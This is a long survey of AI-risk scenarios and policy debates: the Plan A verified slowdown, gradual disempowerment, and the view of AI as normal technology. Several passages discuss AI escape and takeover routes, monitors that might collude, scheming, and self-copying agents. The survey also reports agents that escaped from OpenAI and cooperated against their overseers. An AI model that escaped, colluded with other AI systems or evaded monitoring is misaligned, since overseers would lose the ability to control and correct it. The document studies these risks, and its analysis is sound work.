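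The proposed solution is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, the US and Canada would move to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them rather than lose them to a rival. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The proposal is named "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

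The countries in Plan A try to get most of their progress from larger training runs rather than new algorithms, which are harder to reverse because a country can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm. But research transparency means publishing the algorithms, so if somebody found a far more efficient one, everyone would soon have it. The plan relies on weak incentives to look for such discoveries, and on regulation to slow them down.

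In the Plan A scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field in 2035, and the countries stop there for five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they stop at this level because people could probably still control the AI systems, even if some were misaligned. They would run the systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch them. Vast numbers of the systems would meanwhile work on alignment, and people would move on to superintelligence only once they trusted the results.

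Alexander's main worry about a fifty-year pause is that the deal wouldn't last. The START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project using the estimated 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Hardware will also improve until a university could train a dangerous model, and inspecting large data centres will then no longer be enough. Plan A allows the 2035 pause to continue until alignment is solved, but the longer it continues, the more likely the deal is to fail.

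The deal also has to appeal to both governments at the same time. In reply to a critic, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up with the US, but adds that the US would then have more reason to.

### Which parts are predictions

Plan A is, in its authors' words, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect the US government to adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if it did. Alexander says they followed the rule that America makes wise choices because the story requires it, but everyone else has to behave believably, and other countries try to thwart America whenever that would benefit them.

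The distinction determines what counts as a good criticism. Someone who says that no president would sign the deal has shown only that the plan is unlikely, which the authors already believe. It is more useful to dispute a prediction, for example by arguing that China could hide 20% of its chips. If that were right, the plan would fail even with full support in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute also disputed a prediction, according to Hamamoto. He doubts that the economy could grow by about 50% in 2032 alone, as it does in the story, in any realistic scenario.

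In practice, the two parts are harder to separate. A government able to propose this deal in 2029 would have to be unusually far-sighted, which would also help it with everything afterwards. A government that signed reluctantly, after a scandal, might get much worse results from the same text. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* also pointed out that *AI 2040* assumes politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought politicians who saw it that way might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility *AI 2040* doesn't explore.

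### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare Plan A with the other main ways the US could respond. In Plan B, the government merges the leading American projects, sabotages China's and uses the extra lead time to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety for a few months, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Plan S is an indefinite halt, close to the one MIRI's researchers favour.

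The authors refer readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens after Plan C, and to its race ending for what happens after Plan D. They call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", so they now think that the side they favored in OpenBrain's vote was offering far too little.

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the figures from a supplement to *AI 2040*, along with five authors' odds that each plan is the one that actually happens:

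| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend some of the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
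| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Included in "other" |

Even if people avoid an AI takeover, Lifland's figures imply only a 58% chance of a great future under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. One reason is that a president or chief executive who controlled the only superintelligence could become a dictator. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids this only because the committee behaves well.

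These numbers are personal judgements, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in them. The authors disagree widely about Plan C. Larsen, who led the project, and Kokotajlo put the risk of AI takeover under it at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan D, Kokotajlo's odds imply a risk of 90% and Greenblatt's imply 45%. The two sets of figures use slightly different definitions, but in both, even a short slowdown is 20 to 25 percentage points safer than a race. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt therefore roughly agree on how much that decision would help, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

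Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even Plan A carries about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The individual authors' estimates in the supplement are higher, at 19 to 30% for AI takeover alone.

Plan A is unlikely, so multiplying each plan's benefit by its probability favours preparing for the more probable plans. Campaigning is different because it can change which plan happens. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.47 points, compared with 0.15 for moving it to Plan C. A campaigner should therefore prefer Plan C only if it is more than three times as easy to bring about.

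Some researchers already work on the less ambitious plans. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for example, is about a Plan C world, in which a responsible company is in the lead and willing to slow down for several months. Kokotajlo now thinks that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. In September 2026 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. Congress could require that cut without a treaty.

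The authors are much less critical of Plan S and say it might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect the halt under Plan S to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have had only weak AI systems to study until then, so the race would restart with less progress on safety. Someone who thinks that countries could keep such an agreement for much longer, or that alignment will take many decades, has good reason to choose Plan S.

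### The writer's hand in the branch point

The main objection to this approach is that a decision looks powerful in a story because the writer made it powerful. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from "roughly the same premises". They chose to have the vote lead to extinction in one branch and prosperity in the other, and wrote in the luck that the second branch needed. The follow-up's writer thought the treaty in that story could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model. The commentator Séb Krier makes a related criticism of *AI 2040*, summarised by Hamamoto, that telling a plan as a story fixes its assumptions and makes it look more coherent than it is.

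The writers' best reply is that they couldn't write whatever story they liked. They wanted a safer slowdown ending but couldn't write a believable one. They concluded from this that a few months' delay was a poor plan, which was part of why they looked for a better one. They also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises, in which other people made the decisions, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* answers more bluntly that critics who think the story is made up and none of it will happen should get to work on an alternative.

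That answer is a fair response to critics who have no plan of their own, but it doesn't show that any particular decision has the effect described in the scenario. Failing to write a believable ending is some evidence about both the world and the writers. After trying two other endings, the follow-up's author arrived at one very like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and couldn't tell whether this reflected "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination. Agreement between these scenarios is weak evidence because the same small group wrote or advised on all of them.

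A few decisions matter so much in these stories largely because all of them assume rapid AI progress. The follow-up's author expects events to run much the same way whether the crisis comes in 2027 or 2035, as long as AI then improves as quickly as the project expects. When a year of research takes less than a week, one committee meeting can decide a great deal. If the same progress took twenty years, the committee would meet hundreds of times, and people could lose control without any single vote being decisive.

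## The view that control can be lost gradually, without one decisive failure

The view that control can be lost gradually grew out of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes two ways people could lose control: one that is slow throughout, and one that ends suddenly, but only after people have come to depend heavily on machines. Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would start with a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

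### Christiano's whimper and bang

In the slow version, "going out with a whimper", people can lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, an AI system can try many messages on Bob and learn which ones persuade him to vote for Alice, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI improves, society gets much better at hitting measurable targets, and those targets move further from what people wanted when they set them.

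Police forces, for example, use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually they do it by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors get richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better targets. Later the world becomes too complicated for anyone to do this unaided, so AI systems take over that job, and they also pursue something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because people really are getting richer, well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there "may not be any discrete point" at which they agree that it is.

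The sudden version, "going out with a bang", adds AI systems that seek influence. Training may produce them by accident, because performing well in training helps such systems gain influence. At first, they gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Their incentives change once the world relies so heavily on automation that people couldn't recover from many systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then start a chain of failures. People couldn't rebuild as they would after an ordinary accident, because they would face capable systems they couldn't get rid of. Control could also be lost without any destruction, if military leaders found that the machines ignored their orders.

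In both versions, people might not notice when they become too dependent on the AI systems to remove them, because nothing has to break at that point. Christiano adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never agree to pay for expensive precautions.

A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. Christiano thought AI might openly take over within perhaps a year of people losing control. He also thought people would more likely than not align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

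### Harms that feed one another

Christiano's slow failure has one main cause, whereas *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers what could happen if many different harms from AI built up together. Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt event, typically the act of a superintelligence, as in MIRI's argument. An "accumulative" risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On this account, it is a mistake to separate existential risks from the social harms that AI ethicists study, since those harms could add up to an existential risk.

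Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. The public no longer trusts official information, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

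The argument depends on feedback between the harms. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. Damage keeps growing if it causes new damage faster than people repair it. Suppose that AI adds 10 units of damage to a society every year, and that people repair 30% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at about 33 units. If existing damage also causes new damage at a rate of 20% a year, the total levels off at 100. At 35%, it grows without limit, even though AI still adds only 10 units a year. Kasirzadeh also expects society to become less able to correct itself, which would make runaway growth more likely.

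These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations of the feedback as a next step.

A more serious difficulty is that civilisations have collapsed before, and people recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local crisis can become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why it would be permanent. The survivors would still have much of their knowledge, and nothing in the story clearly prevents them from rebuilding, so the catastrophe it describes might be recoverable.

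### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to expect permanence, one that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people's work, which limits how badly people can be neglected. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI could replace people in most roles, both the steering and the dependence would weaken.

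Companies pay wages because they need workers. If AI systems do nearly every job better and more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income and, with it, most of their influence over what the economy produces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process continuing until people can't afford basic necessities. No single AI system or event causes the harm, so much of the protection would have to come from how society adapts to AI and provides for people's needs.

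Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated state to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens. A strike would put little pressure on a government that taxed AI profits and used machines to keep order.

Culture has had to keep people alive and productive, because a society whose beliefs ruined its members would die out or lose to its neighbours. If machines do the work, a society can survive and compete even if its beliefs harm its members. By then, AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and be many people's closest companions.

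In principle, each of these systems could make up for failures in the others. If wages disappeared, for example, voters could make the state redistribute the profits. But companies that gained from automation would use their money to influence both the law and public opinion. People would also become more dependent on whichever system still worked. Those who lived entirely on state payments would have no wages to fall back on if the government stopped protecting their interests.

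Control can be lost gradually even if no AI system plots against anyone, because a company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake will probably be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and may lose to them.

### Why the loss could last, and why no single decision stands out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence could itself remove those means, because taking back control would require the money, legal authority, skills and ability to organise that people would have been losing. Any country that tried to take back control alone would also put itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could plausibly be extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food, and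 an economy that no longer depended on them might use those resources for other things.

Each step towards this outcome can be sensible and easy to reverse. For example, a ministry might let an AI system draft regulations because its drafts are better, then stop hiring people who can write them. Suppose 300 such decisions each raise the risk of permanent disempowerment by a tenth of a percentage point. Together they add 30 points, but someone looking for the most important decision would find none worth contesting. Whoever makes each decision also gets most of its benefit and bears very little of the risk. *AI 2027* branches at the committee's vote, but a writer would have trouble finding a comparable branch point in a gradual loss of control. The most useful decisions may be general ones, such as a rule about which jobs must stay with people.

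### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI computer scientist who disputed MIRI's threshold argument, offered a more turbulent version of this view in a July 2026 personal essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* The essay covers several ways the arrival of AGI could end badly, including misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power in a few hands. Barak expects things to go well, but guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" with no single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of its participants had intended.

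The table breaks one example from Barak's essay into steps. Most of the remedies in the last column also come from the essay, which lists them separately from the example.

| What happens | How it leads to the next step | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not | Public anger slows the building of data centres | Governments share the gains from AI through a bigger safety net |
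| Computing power runs short | Companies save it for their most profitable customers, so inequality grows | The US and its allies build more computing and energy capacity |
| Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but limited damage | The US government panics | Stronger cybersecurity and screening of DNA orders |
| The government stops the general release of all new models | Only AI companies and security agencies have the best ones, and rumours spread | Narrow limits on specific dangers, with AI monitoring for misuse |
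| One or two secret models act in the outside world without permission | People learn how capable the secret models are | Better alignment, and watchdogs with strong AI of their own |
| China stops releasing open models and begins a secret push for superintelligence | Each country fears the other, as in the race for the hydrogen bomb | Ways to verify a pause, developed in advance |
| One side believes it has a large but temporary lead | It strikes first | Its leaders hold back |

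A country could survive and recover from every event before the last row. The events are dangerous because of how people respond to them. For instance, the ban on new models is an understandable reaction to the attack, but it creates the secrecy that frightens China. Barak prefers to keep advanced models widely available with safeguards.

Breaking one link would stop this exact sequence, but would probably lower the overall risk by much less than the table suggests. A government that prevented the terrorist attack might panic over some other incident six months later. Many different sequences could end in a similar disaster, which also helps Barak answer the objection that such a long story is unlikely to come true. But Barak defines the hot mess partly as a catch-all for outcomes with no clear cause. Such a broad category unsurprisingly seems the most likely, and it is hard to say what evidence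 would count against it.

The story also ends with a decisive event, a first strike that one government could choose not to make. Barak doesn't say whether people could recover from the war that follows. They might, unless the winner used its AI to make its rule permanent or the fighting left AI systems in control.

### Whether people would correct it in time

Tom Davidson, a researcher who mainly worries about AI takeovers and coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people should be able to see a gradual loss of control happening. Takeovers and coups may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices them, and powerful opponents would resist any correction. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to understand the problem, a strong reason to solve it, and very capable AI systems to help, so Davidson thinks much of the work on it can wait.

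Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. People own the capital, so they would receive the profits after wages disappeared, and they could tax any income that AI systems earned. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if AI is aligned, they will have honest advisers to warn them of what is coming. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would compete until they had all lost control. Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power among people, or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, is about ten times as likely as a world in which AI is aligned but everyone still loses power.

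Defenders of the paper reply that correction depends on the same institutions that are weakening. Property has value only while a state enforces ownership. An official title may also carry little power. Britain's tax authority acts in the King's name but takes no instructions from him about the money. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems inherit everything afterwards. If some accept, others have to compete with them.

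The monarchy is a less helpful example than it looks because, as one critic of the argument noted, English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. If AI systems had to take power in the same way, people would notice, and the outcome would look more like an ordinary takeover.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both describe feedback that only makes things worse and a public that mostly watches. Real societies, by contrast, fight over new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI in very different ways, so a setback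 in one need not spread to all.

Such resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power steadily. In the earlier numerical example, resistance could raise the repair rate enough to stop the damage from growing. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Resistance can also make matters worse, as public anger does at the start of Barak's story.

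Davidson is probably right that people could reverse the early stages of a gradual loss of control. But waiting is safe only if the warning signs become convincing while voting, striking and taxation still work, and neither side has shown how long that period would be. Davidson's attempt to strengthen the argument for gradual loss describes how people could fail to use that time. In this scenario, AI companies sell flattering systems that play down the danger, customers prefer them, and the minority who insist on honest AI control a shrinking share of the economy.

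Part of the disagreement is about what counts as losing control. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise allows that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control of their health, provided they can still change doctors. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the equivalent option with AI.

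### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track how much influence people still have in each system. Their suggested measures include the shares of the economy that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture AI produces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects such indicators.

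Figures on AI use can mislead, however. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost nothing important and may be getting far more done. It suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in armed forces might go undetected until people have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition, followed by studies that track the same systems over time.

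*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for RAND, analyzes the loss of human agency in terms of "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. The model tracks how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and whether the smallest ones consist of people or AI systems.

Suppose a committee of five officials decides by majority, so any three of them can carry a vote. If voting AI systems replace the officials one at a time, the number of all-human groups of three falls from ten to four, then to one, then to zero. The third replacement looks no bigger than the first two, but after it the two remaining officials can't pass anything without an AI system's support, including a motion to give the seats back to people.

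AI could also gain influence without having a vote, by choosing which options officials see. Moon and Boudreaux include this in their model, though counting seats would miss it. In their end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition need not include an AI system, so the description would also cover Davidson's fear of a small human elite.

The largest test so far looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

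Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than average.

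That last finding gives some support to the gradual view, because it suggests that companies competing to please customers won't necessarily fix the problem. But the study can't show whether governments or economies are becoming less responsive to people, since someone who follows bad relationship advice from a chatbot can still vote, work and change their mind.

To check more directly whether a loss is recoverable, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to people, and that they keep enough trained staff and institutional knowledge to do so. A tax office, for instance, could switch off its AI systems for a week and see which decisions its staff could still make.

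## The view that most AI failures can be contained and repaired

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can keep deciding what AI systems may do, even as AI becomes far more advanced. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so the term covers technologies that transform society. They expect AI to do so over decades, through a long series of human decisions, with time to notice and repair failures. They don't think keeping control will take drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough.

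### Capability, adoption and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI affects the world in four stages. Researchers make models more capable, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of how slow the later stages can be. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

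Unreliability slows adoption too. A hospital can't do much with an agent that is right 95% of the time if nobody can tell which 5% of its answers are wrong. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

The ChatGPT example also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to reason at length, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as support for their view, because the increase came from a better product rather than a leap in capability. But a company could remove other obstacles just as suddenly, for example by switching on an agent in software that most offices already use.

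Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about adoption. It distinguishes capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. AI can cause a catastrophic loss of control only if it becomes very capable and gains a great deal of power. MIRI's researchers think that a capable enough system will gain that power whatever people do, so safety depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop capable systems from gaining that power, even if nobody solves alignment.

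Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle invoices. Under the security principle of "least privilege", the agent gets access only to what it needs, so it can draft payments from only one account. A circuit breaker stops it once the payments pass a daily limit. Each payment waits a day so that staff have time to cancel it. Even if the agent were brilliant and badly misaligned, the company would lose no more than a few times the daily limit. If a person had to approve every payment, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person would end up approving payments without checking them, or that the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

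They think companies will mostly keep such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the industry on safety, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. In older industries, such as steamboats and meatpacking, companies did compete by cutting corners on safety, until regulation made them bear the cost.

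These are good examples of recoverable failures leading to correction, but a car crash is easy to see and to trace to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor present social media as a case that went differently. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large exception because an army at war has strong reasons to give its AI systems power quickly. And they concede that a company could be so dominant that its failure might cause civilisation to collapse, for example if its agent controlled almost every consumer device. They propose preventing any company from becoming that dominant.

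### Resilience instead of a single barrier

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of an AI catastrophe and don't want governments to base policy on anyone else's. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such estimates lack data comparable to what insurers use. A car insurer has records of millions of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar transitions to advanced AI. The very large gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of extinction risk is another reason to doubt these numbers.

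Yet a government that refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe still has to act on some assumption about it. If it chooses to strengthen hospitals and screen DNA orders rather than halt AI development, it is acting as if catastrophe is not very likely soon. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by making evidence-gathering a policy goal and, in the meantime, favouring measures that would help whichever view of the risk turns out to be right.

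*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls this approach resilience, defined as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It includes paying people who find and report software flaws, tracking dangerous materials and securing power grids. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI, so people who disagree about AI can still agree to pay for it. Jackson (2026) supports resilience for a different reason, arguing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

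The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Governments could at least partly enforce it for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no such bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to control which models companies release and perhaps which research people publish, and expand those controls with each advance.

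They also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one barrier. Suppose that barrier lets through 5 in 100 attacks. Four independent barriers that each stop half would let through about 6 (0.5⁴ = 6.25%). But if one barrier fails completely, the single-barrier system lets through all 100 attacks, while the four-barrier system lets through only 12 or 13. A method that made powerful models much cheaper to train could suddenly break the single barrier, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected every other defence.

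Concentrating control also creates dangers, because whoever holds that control can easily abuse it. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the government had succeeded, it would have made everyone's data less secure to stop a few criminals.

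MIRI's researchers would reply that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, and their proposed off switch depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt that these controls can hold back the spread of capabilities for long. They also accept that limiting access might help briefly if defenders use the time.

A serious problem for the whole approach is that defenders might not use it. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and hospitals to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Both they and *AI 2027* support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but none of this had led to concrete federal action by May 2026. A fair comparison of nonproliferation and resilience would consider how governments would actually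 enforce the first and fund the second.

### How they have answered the gains of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. The journalist Derek Thompson questioned that view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asking whether AI is normal at all. He accepted the slow economic impact, but thought AI's dangers could appear in new fields and surprise even its developers.

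In their reply, they concede that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They think the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their preferred precedent is the automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more, because defenders had better access to their own systems. They also acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, and they expect AI to put schools and hospitals at real risk.

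Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more explicit about what AI agents can do. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they agreed there was growing evidence that agents could work alone on some tasks for very long periods, and they asked for independent tests.

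The bigger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. In 2025 they said that this would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside limits on what AI systems may do. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, though this possibility did not worry him much.

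In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This result is evidence about the agents tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better ones. It is weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up research while people still choose the questions.

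### Barak's bounded misalignment

Boaz Barak bases his argument on how AI models fail, not on slow adoption. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he describes today's misalignment as "bounded". A model may cheat on a task, misunderstand it, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks obvious rules, but its behavior is still related to the task. By and large, it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal.

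If this is right, people can use AI to monitor AI. Suppose one model writes software and another checks it for sabotage. Each might do its job badly, but they have no shared secret goal that would make the second cover for the first. The monitor can then be at least as capable as the model it watches. Adding monitors also helps, unless they are all colluding with the first model. If each one catches 60% of bad actions and they make their mistakes independently, three together will catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

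But bounded misalignment rules out only collusion. Monitors with similar training may overlook the same things, and if they all miss the same 10% of bad actions, they can't catch more than 90% however many there are. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in 2026 are also a problem for Barak's argument, because they cooperated against the people in charge even though their cheating stayed related to their tasks.

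Barak also wants companies to keep releasing models publicly, each only somewhat more capable than the last, so that many people can examine them. He worries that failures could stay hidden for longer inside a company or security agency, where the use of AI is most sensitive. Monitoring can also deter people from misusing public models. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk was a refusal, but not if monitoring might expose the whole plan.

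Releasing a model gradually works best if the company can withdraw the model later. It can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The faults also have to become noticeable while they are small, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt will happen.

Barak does not rule out scheming in more capable models, and he expects it to become harder to test for. He therefore thinks developers should monitor a model throughout its training, to catch scheming before the model is good at it. He is also unsure how misalignment will change once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. If each generation multiplies its predecessor's misalignment by 0.9, about 35% of the original misalignment is left after ten generations. With a factor of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times the original. Barak thinks a factor of exactly 1 is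 implausible. He is optimistic that enough investment will make misalignment shrink, but says this "remains to be seen".

### What recovery requires

To recover from a failure, people have to notice it, have the authority to act, contain it and get essential services working again, so being able to stop it in principle is not enough. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps in how ready governments and companies are for each of the first three steps in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

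**Detection.** Governments and developers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. They depend mostly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify open models with little oversight. The RAND team wants shared criteria for detection, better benchmarks and some tracking of computing resources.

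There is no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. If a company's engineers find an agent copying itself, they need to know who can order a shutdown and whom they must tell. Somani and colleagues recommend written procedures, regular drills, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a legal duty to report incidents.

Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment may fail if the system has already gained control of substantial resources. Delay therefore makes containment harder. For example, if an agent's copies double every six hours, a single copy becomes 4 after 12 hours and 256 after two days. If officials then spend another day arguing over who is in charge, there will be 4,096.

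**Restoration.** Containment can cause great harm, because shutting down an AI system also shuts down whatever depends on it. A hospital that cuts off its scheduling system needs clean backups, staff who can manage appointments without it and a way to check that the replacement is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to make an AI system's actions reversible would help most at this stage. A gradual loss of control would make restoration harder, because the staff trained to work without the system may be gone.

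All four steps are ordinary emergency management, which supports the idea that AI failures are manageable. But this depends on the organisation having prepared, and Somani and colleagues found that much of the preparation had not happened.

### A stronger opponent, or a failure nobody sees
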